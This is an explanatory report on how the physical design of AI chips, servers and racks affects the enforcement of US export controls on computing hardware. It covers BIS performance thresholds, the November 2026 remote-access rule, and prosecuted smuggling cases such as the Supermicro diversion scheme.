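# How the physical design of AI chips affects the enforcement of compute controls

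## The hardware, from die to rack, and the export controls on it

Compute controls are government rules on who may buy, hold or use the processors that train and run AI models. The best-known are the US export controls on advanced semiconductors, which the government has sought to tighten since 2018. The stated intent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, is to restrict China's access to the technology, its ability to produce advanced chips, and its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them.

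An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of those. Buyers can get them as a card that one person can carry, in a server that holds eight, or in a liquid-cooled cabinet that holds 72 and weighs more than a tonne. The export rules describe chips mainly by their performance, but customs officers and inspectors handle the physical hardware. Its form matters a good deal for some enforcement tasks and hardly at all for others, because of how the parts fit together.

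### From die to rack

Nvidia's Blackwell generation, introduced in 2024, includes hardware at every level from die to rack. The lowest level is the die, a single piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The B200, the generation's main accelerator, contains two dies, joined by a link fast enough for software to treat them as one processor. A bare die has no memory to work from and no connection to a power supply, so the packager mounts the two dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a common base of fine wiring. The finished component is called the package, and its joints are meant to be permanent. The package is the smallest unit that can do an accelerator's work, though it still needs a board to supply power and carry its signals.

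That board comes in several forms. One is a card that fits a standard slot in an ordinary server and runs there alone. Nvidia has sold the H200, from the preceding Hopper generation, in this form among others. The B200 is a module that plugs into a larger baseboard made for it. Another form, which Nvidia calls the GB200 Superchip, puts two Blackwell accelerators and an ordinary processor on one board. Supermicro, an American server maker, lists up to 372 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per Superchip, or 186 gigabytes per accelerator.

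An eight-GPU server is a metal box containing one baseboard with eight GPU modules. Switch chips on the baseboard connect the modules through NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, so that they can work together on one model. The box has its own processors, power supplies, fans and network ports, so it can run without other servers if it has electricity, cool air and a network cable. A technician can remove a single module for repair, but the module works only in a compatible baseboard.

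A rack-scale system moves that boundary outwards to the whole cabinet. Supermicro's version of the GB200 NVL72 is about 2.2 metres high, 0.6 wide and 1.1 deep. It holds 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and two ordinary processors. Nine switch trays connect all 72 accelerators at 1.8 terabytes per second each, so software can address the cabinet as if it were one GPU. Eight power shelves, four of them in reserve, supply every tray. A compute tray slides out for maintenance, but as sold it depends on the cabinet for electricity, coolant and its connection to the other accelerators. The claim that nobody can smuggle such a rack rests on this dependence as well as on the rack's size.

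| | Eight-GPU server (Nvidia DGX B200) | Rack-scale system (GB200 NVL72) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 | 72 |
| Weight | about 140 kg | about 1,400 kg |
| Power | about 14 kW | 125–135 kW |
| Cooling | air (other makers also offer liquid-cooled versions) | liquid, piped to the chips |
| Approximate price | $0.5 million | $3 million |

The rack's power and cooling figures come from Supermicro. The other specifications are rounded. The prices are rough market figures from 2024 and 2025, because Nvidia does not publish list prices for either machine.

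Both machines draw about 1.8 kilowatts and weigh between 17 and 20 kilograms per accelerator. They differ in the smallest amount that a buyer can order, move and switch on. The smaller machine draws 14 kilowatts, while the rack draws about 130 kilowatts and takes up less floor space than a desk.

That concentration is the reason for liquid cooling. In an air-cooled server, fans blow air across a block of metal fins on top of each package, and the building's air conditioning removes the heat from the room. Air carries little heat for its volume, so this becomes impractical when the accelerators are close together. Direct liquid cooling puts a cold plate, a metal plate with channels inside, on each hot component. Coolant runs through the plates to a coolant distribution unit, which circulates it and transfers the heat to a separate water circuit in the building. Supermicro offers a 250-kilowatt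 unit that fits inside the rack and a 1.3-megawatt unit that stands in the row and could serve nine or ten racks. For sites with no cooling tower or water supply, it also sells a 180- or 240-kilowatt option that transfers heat from the liquid to the air. Liquid-cooled racks therefore do not always need a building with a water plant, and an inspector who looked only for a water plant could miss them.

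### Who makes, assembles and sells it

Nvidia designs its accelerators, and other companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, produces the dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC and specialised assembly and test firms package the chips. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Foxconn then build the modules and boards into servers and racks, often in a different country from where the die was made. Supermicro, for example, has production sites in California, Europe and Asia.

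A large cloud company may buy straight from the server maker, while smaller buyers often go through distributors and resellers. The owner of the hardware may then rent its computing power to customers who never see the machine. A server can change hands several times without leaving its box. A rack usually comes with more equipment and services. Supermicro, for example, sells the NVL72 with cooling equipment, networking, management software and on-site installation, so its staff may well have been in the room where the machine runs. Those staff are useful witnesses for an enforcer, but only to the first installation.

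### What BIS does, and the terms it uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations, decides on licence applications and investigates violations. A licence is government permission for a specified transaction. Under the regulations, three kinds of transaction may need one. An export takes an item out of the United States, a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or its use within one foreign country. The end user is the person abroad who finally uses the item, not the forwarders and dealers who handle it on the way.

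Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad with US technology can need a US licence even if it has never been in the United States (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). An accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan and another firm builds into a server in Malaysia can therefore remain under US control.

Many of the duties depend on what a seller knows, and "knowledge" legally includes having reason to know and being aware of a high probability. A reseller who notices warning signs and ships anyway therefore cannot use its failure to ask questions as a defence. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, BIS first penalised an exporter on the basis of such knowledge in a July 2025 settlement. The company's penalty was $140 million, and it agreed to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case.

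### The rules for China in December 2026

Accelerators above the US performance thresholds need a licence for export to China. For the most advanced of them, BIS applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant can show good reason otherwise. In January 2026 it relaxed that policy and now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP, a measure that combines operations per second with the bit length of the numbers) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. Nvidia's B200 does not, because its TPP is roughly 36,000 based on the company's published speeds.

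A product qualifies for case-by-case review only if its shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also certify that American orders will not be delayed. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and describe its physical security. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, chips exported under the policy must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, before they go to China.

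Little hardware is moving along this route at present. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing has also restricted imports, and Reuters reported earlier in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips are already in China. The policy may change again, as Jensen Huang, who returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, faces questions on export controls from three House committees and the Senate Banking Committee (Occhino, *Jensen Huang faces Congress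 after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*, 2026).

The licence requirement depends on the buyer's nationality as well as the delivery address. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for these chips wherever they are delivered. For deliveries to such companies outside China, the presumption of denial also applies to the H200 class.

### The interim final rule of November 2026

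The current law on countries through which hardware has leaked, or might leak, is less than a month old. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it is already binding while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, but the chips are the same.

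The rule now requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced accelerators to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk there of diversion to unauthorised places or users. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several wider groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

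Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs plans to address the same problem by aligning the island's export rules with the US foreign direct product rule. The aim is to keep Taiwan, where most of the chips originate, from becoming a transshipment point. As of early November, the plan had not become a regulation.

The larger change in the US rule concerns remote use of chips. BIS had held in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that until November 2026, US export controls did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting out chips to a customer who could not legally have been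 sent them. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run.

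"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. A B200 has roughly 36,000 TPP, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. That is about 42 eight-GPU servers, or fewer than five rack-scale cabinets. The rule counts data centres that work together over a network as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by spreading machines over several buildings. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on both the threshold and the aggregation method.

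A licence is also required if a data centre bought its chips for a permitted purpose and later begins to serve such customers above the threshold, whether or not the present holder took part in the original purchase. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable", so litigation or revision is possible.

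Two further changes matter less for hardware already in use. Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre accelerators unless they can show otherwise, and the rule narrows the ways they can do so, depending on where the chip's designer is based. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the US government never enforced.

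The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment, but the two are quite different to enforce. An enforcer can, at least in principle, check a licence condition about a server's location by going to look at the server. Looking at it won't show who uses it or how much, because use leaves no trace on the outside of the hardware, whether it is a loose card or a full rack.

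### What enforcement involves

To enforce the controls, an exporter or customs officer must first be able to tell from a specification whether an item needs a licence. For some chips, this depends on the area of the die as well as on speed. Enforcers must also deal with diversion. Cases of theft and smuggling give some evidence of which forms of hardware people take, and so of whether a rack is harder to divert than a server. Finally, enforcers have to follow shipments through the chain of dealers and inspect the equipment after installation.

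Where inspectors have little access, they can use a building's electricity and cooling to check what could run inside. BIS already applies this idea in its guidance to sellers. According to Morgan Lewis, one of the warning signs the agency published in May 2025 is a data centre that cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling or floor space for the servers it has ordered. Other proposals would collect evidence from the hardware itself, either by timing a chip's signed replies to estimate its location or by recording how much computation it has done. No US rule described above requires either method. Anyone requiring them would have to decide whether to build the mechanism into the chip, the server or the rack, which determines how many accelerators one device covers and whether it still works after someone takes the machine apart.

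## Defining the controlled item by speed, die area and connections

Officials cannot list every controlled chip by name, because chipmakers release products faster than an agency can amend its regulations. BIS therefore defines the controlled item by quantities that an engineer can measure or calculate. Since 2022 it has used arithmetic speed, the rate of data exchange between chips, die area, transistor count and memory bandwidth. Nvidia responded to the early definitions by lawfully designing accelerators for China that fell just outside them.

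### The bandwidth limit of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two entries to the US control list, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it reached both a speed limit and a connection limit. The speed limit was 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the connection limit as the ability to exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more, in both directions combined, with chips other than volatile memory (working memory that loses its contents without power). This excluded an accelerator's traffic with its own memory, so the limit mainly counted traffic with other accelerators.

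Connections matter because developers train a large model on thousands of accelerators at once, which split the arithmetic and continually exchange results. If the links are slow, the accelerators have to wait for each other's results. A limit on links should therefore hinder large clusters much more than a chip that works alone. The limits on speed and links both matched Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre accelerator from 2020, which scores 4,992 for speed and has links of 600 gigabytes per second.

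The entry covered only chips that reached both limits, so reducing either one took a chip out of it. Within weeks, Nvidia released the A800, which had the A100's arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, also with links of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a limit that software could lift would not have exempted a chip. Each Chinese version used the same die as the original, so an officer inspecting a shipment had little except the part number to tell them apart.

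BIS concluded within a year that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and later evidence supports this conclusion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers put considerable work into managing communication between the chips, so the limit probably made training somewhat harder, but it did not prevent a large run.

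### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this was the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made speed sufficient on its own and gave it an exact definition:

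TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the computation an AI model requires. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts this as two operations, so an exporter can usually take "2 × MacTOPS" straight from a data sheet. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The highest result across bit lengths counts. The exporter adds up the results for all processing units on the chip.

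For the H100 module used in eight-GPU servers, Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraflops (trillion operations per second) at 16 bits. That figure is for calculations that use "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros, but the regulation counts only dense arithmetic. The dense figure is half as large, 989.5 teraflops, and multiplying it by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip is twice as fast.

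The new quantity in 2023 was performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The H100's die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. The applicable area includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon's surface instead of lying flat in it. All leading-edge logic processes use such transistors. The area excludes memory stacks, as well as the base under the dies if its maker used an older, planar process.

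BIS wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. Suppose that a company could divide the H100's circuits equally among four small dies and sell each as a separate chip. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4. A chip gets under a density limit only by doing less work per square millimetre, which makes it a poor use of expensive silicon. The thresholds for data-centre chips combine the two measures:

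| TPP | Upper tier (3A090.a) | Lower tier (3A090.b) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any density | – |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | density 5.92 or more | density 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | density 5.92 or more | density 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Die area therefore affects the classification only of chips with a speed rating between 1,600 and 4,800. This helps enforcers, because a heat spreader or cold plate usually hides the dies and makers do not always publish die sizes. Enforcers can classify an H100 or B200 from the speed on its data sheet alone.

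The A800 and H800 both exceed a TPP of 4,800, so the new rule covered them. Nvidia's next accelerator for China, the H20, used a die of the same area as the H100's with most of the arithmetic capacity unavailable. It reaches 148 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Its TPP was therefore just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density was under the 3.2 threshold that applied in the band below 2,400.

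| Accelerator | TPP | Performance density | Links between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

These are calculations from published or widely reported specifications, for the 80-gigabyte versions of the first four.

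The H20 was a better product than you would expect from its TPP. It had the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links, which the 2023 rule no longer limited, and it read its memory faster than an H100. An accelerator that generates text spends much of its time reading the model from memory, so memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement by letter, without changing the formulas. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. A letter takes effect at once, but a customs officer or reseller who reads only the published thresholds would not know of it. The government began to grant H20 licences that summer.

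The 2023 definition also covered products that had not been sold as AI hardware, such as the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, because more and more consumer chips would otherwise cross the thresholds as they improve. For consumer chips above 4,800 and data-centre chips in the lower tier, BIS created an exception under which an exporter to China notifies it and waits up to 25 days for an objection. Whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centres depends on the seller's plans and advertising, so an inspector cannot determine it by measuring the chip.

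### What a chip factory can check

TPP and performance density describe a finished accelerator, but a foundry makes dies to other companies' designs and may never see the finished product. It has to rely on its customer's statement of the speed. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and even with the file, the speed would be difficult to work out. Another firm may then package several dies together, so that a die of modest performance ends up in a controlled accelerator. BIS describes these problems in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which relies on the manufacturing process and the die area, both of which the foundry knows.

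The rule concerns logic chips made on a process of the 16/14-nanometre class or finer, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to export such a chip must presume that it belongs in the upper tier and is meant for a data centre. One way to rebut the presumption is to estimate the number of transistors:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area in square millimetres

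Transistor density means the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, not the number the designer put there, so it can be determined without the design file. The presumption no longer applies if the total for the finished package is below 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, this limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. An older BIS warning sign applied only above 50 billion transistors and only with high-bandwidth memory, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could still reach the performance thresholds.

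The H100 has 80 billion transistors, but Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion, so transistor count does not distinguish accelerators from other large modern chips. BIS dealt with this by exempting companies it trusts. Its 2025 rule lists 33 approved designers, including Apple and Nvidia, whose chips are not subject to the presumption. BIS accepts a transistor count only from a foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, or from one of 24 approved packaging firms. Designers from Taiwan and a number of allied countries could also be exempted temporarily if the foundry sent BIS quarterly reports and a vetting form on the designer.

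*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the attestations cover all logic chips on these processes, whether or not the chips are controlled. This places little burden on a large designer on the list, but a start-up with an ordinary product has to prove that its chip is not controlled. The November 2026 rule has since narrowed the ways to do so. The presumption does not apply to finished computers, so it mainly affects the dies and packages that foundries send to designers and packaging firms.

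### The terms for the H200

The January 2026 policy on sales to China uses a TPP limit of 21,000 to separate the controlled chips that BIS will consider case by case from those it will normally refuse. Chips below the limit can still need a licence, because control begins at less than a quarter of that level. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP of 15,832. *BIS Reverses Course*, by Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, calculates 20,800 for AMD's MI325X. AMD's unrounded specification gives about 20,900, less than half a per cent below the limit. BIS names the H200 and MI325X in the rule and evidently set the limit so that both would fall below it.

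The second limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the feature that made the H20 stronger than it looked. The H200 (4,800) and MI325X (6,000) fall below this limit, while the B200 (8,000) exceeds it. Exporters must count memory both inside the package and on the board around it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. It caps exports of each product at half its American shipments, measured in aggregate TPP. A chip made only for the Chinese market would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. These two conditions do more than the performance limits to prevent another A800 or H20.

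The laboratory test in this policy is a stricter check than the general definition, under which an exporter takes the speed from the manufacturer's brochure. The laboratory chooses its own sample and measures TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. The exporter must also state the chip's peak power consumption and explain any change in its specifications since launch.

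The laboratories had little time to show how well this works before Nvidia stopped shipping. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, had told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described limited deliveries in August and reported that each buyer was allowed up to 100,000 units but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

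### Half of a two-die product

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing another accelerator for China, the B30A. The B300, which succeeded the B200 that year, joins two large dies in one package. The B30A would have one die and about half the B300's speed.

The B300 performs up to 15,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. The B30A, with one die instead of two, would have a TPP of about 30,000. Nvidia has not published the area of these dies, but if each measures about 800 mm², both products have a density of roughly 37, because removing one die halves both speed and area. The B30A would be far inside the upper tier by either measure, so Nvidia could not have sold it to China without a licence, and the dispute was over whether the government should grant one.

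President Trump said that month that he might accept a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent. Nvidia argued that if it could not sell to China, Chinese developers would build on domestic chips and software, and American companies would lose both revenue and influence. Opponents, including the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, replied that a chip with half the speed at half the price gives the same computing power per dollar, so a buyer could order twice as many.

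Twice as many packages need more boards, cabling and space, and a model spread over more chips loses some time to communication. These drawbacks are modest if the single-die chip keeps fast links. Halving the chip therefore achieves little unless the government also limits quantity. It would matter a great deal under a limit on the number of units, but a limit on aggregate TPP would make the size of each chip almost irrelevant. The White House said in November 2025 that it was not interested in selling Blackwell chips to China at that time. The January terms also excluded the B30A, which would pass the memory bandwidth test, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, but fail the TPP test.

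### Counting by chip, by server or by cluster

All these thresholds apply to the individual chip, even when it ships inside a larger machine. Entry 4A090 covers a computer or assembly if any one chip in it meets the upper-tier limit, and BIS does not add the chips together. An H100 module needs a licence for China, and so does a server with eight of them. A server with eight H20s needed none under the 2023 formulas, although its combined TPP of about 18,900 exceeds that of an H100. Building a chip into a larger system therefore does not remove the control, and a rack-scale system with 72 accelerators is legally no more controlled than one of them.

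This method is easier for an honest exporter because the designer classifies the chip once, and every later seller can use the result without knowing what else the customer owns. It still creates work. BIS expected the 2022 controls on chips and computers to bring 1,600 additional licence applications a year. Many servers also contain encryption and so belong under other entries of the control list. The 2022 rule covered these with a general phrase about items of equal performance. One commenter told BIS that the new rules affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, each of which needed analysis or marking. BIS denied that the rules were too complex, but in 2023 it replaced the phrase with specific paragraphs in nine entries.

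A control on whole systems can catch large numbers of weaker chips working together, which a chip threshold misses. The 2022 rule included such a control, for items going into a "supercomputer". According to the accounting firm KPMG, the rule defined this as a system that performs at least 100 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). At Nvidia's published 64-bit speed, about 35 GB200 NVL72 cabinets would qualify, and they would fill less than a twentieth of that space, so the volume limit was more relevant to older, bulkier machines. The 64-bit measure also suits scientific simulation better than AI, which mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

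TPP is easier to add up across a system. Licence applicants must already state the total for each item they export and attach a purchase order, according to the regulations as shown on CustomsMobile in August 2026. The November 2026 rule extends the sum to a whole data centre, with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The data-centre total is closer to what the government cares about, since it determines how large a model someone can train there, but it is much harder for a seller to establish. A single B200 server can take a site over the threshold, so the server's status depends on what the buyer has already installed, which other sites they have connected and whom they serve. The seller has to ask the buyer for this information, and a customs officer cannot check it by inspecting the shipment.

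## What theft and smuggling cases show about the hardware taken

Machines can be diverted by smuggling or theft, and enforcers learn of the two in different ways. In smuggling, the buyer on the invoice knowingly passes the machines to a customer who could not legally have received them. The seller has been paid and is missing no stock, so its accounts show nothing wrong. When machines are stolen, the owner will normally call the police and the insurer within days.

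The criminal cases below that involve controlled accelerators are all for smuggling, and most have not reached a verdict. In the United States, a criminal complaint is a sworn accusation, and an indictment means that a grand jury found enough evidence to justify a trial. In Taiwan, prosecutors indict without a grand jury. Neither a complaint nor an indictment proves guilt, and a guilty plea establishes it only for the person who makes the plea.

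### Accelerators outside their servers

The smallest recorded shipments were carried in luggage. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* described a 26-year-old Chinese student who had flown home from Singapore the previous autumn with six Nvidia accelerators packed among his clothes and shoes, for which he received $100 each. A year earlier, Reuters had found vendors in Shenzhen's electronics markets who could supply small numbers of A100s. Both accounts are press reports, not court findings, but they are plausible because a card fits in a suitcase and works in an ordinary server.

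Commercial smugglers ship the same kind of item by freight. In August 2025 US prosecutors filed a criminal complaint charging two Chinese nationals in California with exporting H100s and RTX 4090 gaming cards without licences.

Operation Gatekeeper, which US authorities announced in December 2025, was a much larger case. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export H100 and H200 accelerators worth at least $160 million, which is between 4,000 and 6,400 accelerators at a rough market price of $25,000 to $40,000 each. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, and the authorities seized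 over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation. As of December 2025, both were in custody and the charges were unproven. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, allegedly had accelerators bought under false pretences and relabelled in US warehouses with the name of a nonexistent company. The export papers described them as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped organise inspections of the goods for a Hong Kong logistics firm. Prosecutors say he also discussed what false story might persuade the authorities to release detained equipment.

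Millions of electronic components pass through customs, so officers depend heavily on the label and paperwork to identify an accelerator outside its server. Prosecutors say both were false in this case. BIS began considering licences for the H200 a month after the announcement, but that does not make an earlier unlicensed export lawful.

The Florida case, which prosecutors made public in November 2025, involved both loose accelerators and complete machines. The indictment charges Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they used a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal, to buy accelerators and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Raymond allegedly supplied the hardware through his electronics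 company in Alabama.

The indictment covers four shipments. Two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which contained 50 loose H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines with H100s. The Justice Department calls these machines "supercomputers", but they were most likely eight-GPU servers, which would make 80 H100s in total. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China, a small sum compared with those in the cases that follow.

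### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China on a far larger scale. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw is a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom the authorities call a "fixer".

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how prosecutors say the trade worked. Liaw and Chang dealt with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked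 them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Supermicro's compliance staff, who had to approve the sales, received false records that listed the Southeast Asian company as the end user.

News reports say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At about $0.5 million for a B200 server, $510 million would buy roughly 1,000 machines. The number may be higher because servers with older accelerators cost less, although the head of the FBI's New York office spoke of "hundreds of servers". *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the indictment lists B200, H100 and H200 accelerators, and servers containing them, as controlled items. Nothing in these accounts suggests a rack-scale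 system, and machines that a freight firm can repack one by one are almost certainly eight-GPU servers or something of similar size.

Supermicro's compliance staff wanted to see that the buyer had the servers, but the machines had already left for China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants therefore staged thousands of "dummy" servers, nonworking physical copies, where the buyer claimed to keep its purchases. Photographs released by the Justice Department show rows of them in a warehouse the buyer had rented, ready for a Supermicro audit in August 2025.

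Some of the same replicas appeared again at a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker unpacking the replicas beforehand, putting new labels and serial numbers on them and their boxes, and repacking them. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the inspectors were deceived.

An eight-GPU server looks the same from the outside whether or not it contains anything useful. Someone who counts boxes and reads serial numbers is checking only the case and the label, and the defendants could apparently obtain thousands of both. The replicas must have cost very little compared with the value of the real machines.

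Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun admitted four counts under an agreement with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators. According to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, the court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which might matter to the defence. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain untested, although Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that servers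 went to China.

### Other cases involving whole servers

The EarthMade case resembles the Supermicro case but has fewer known participants. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a dealer near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) puts the value of the servers at more than $300 million. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) adds that the alleged sales went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents about the users and destinations. The three charges, all of them allegations, are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

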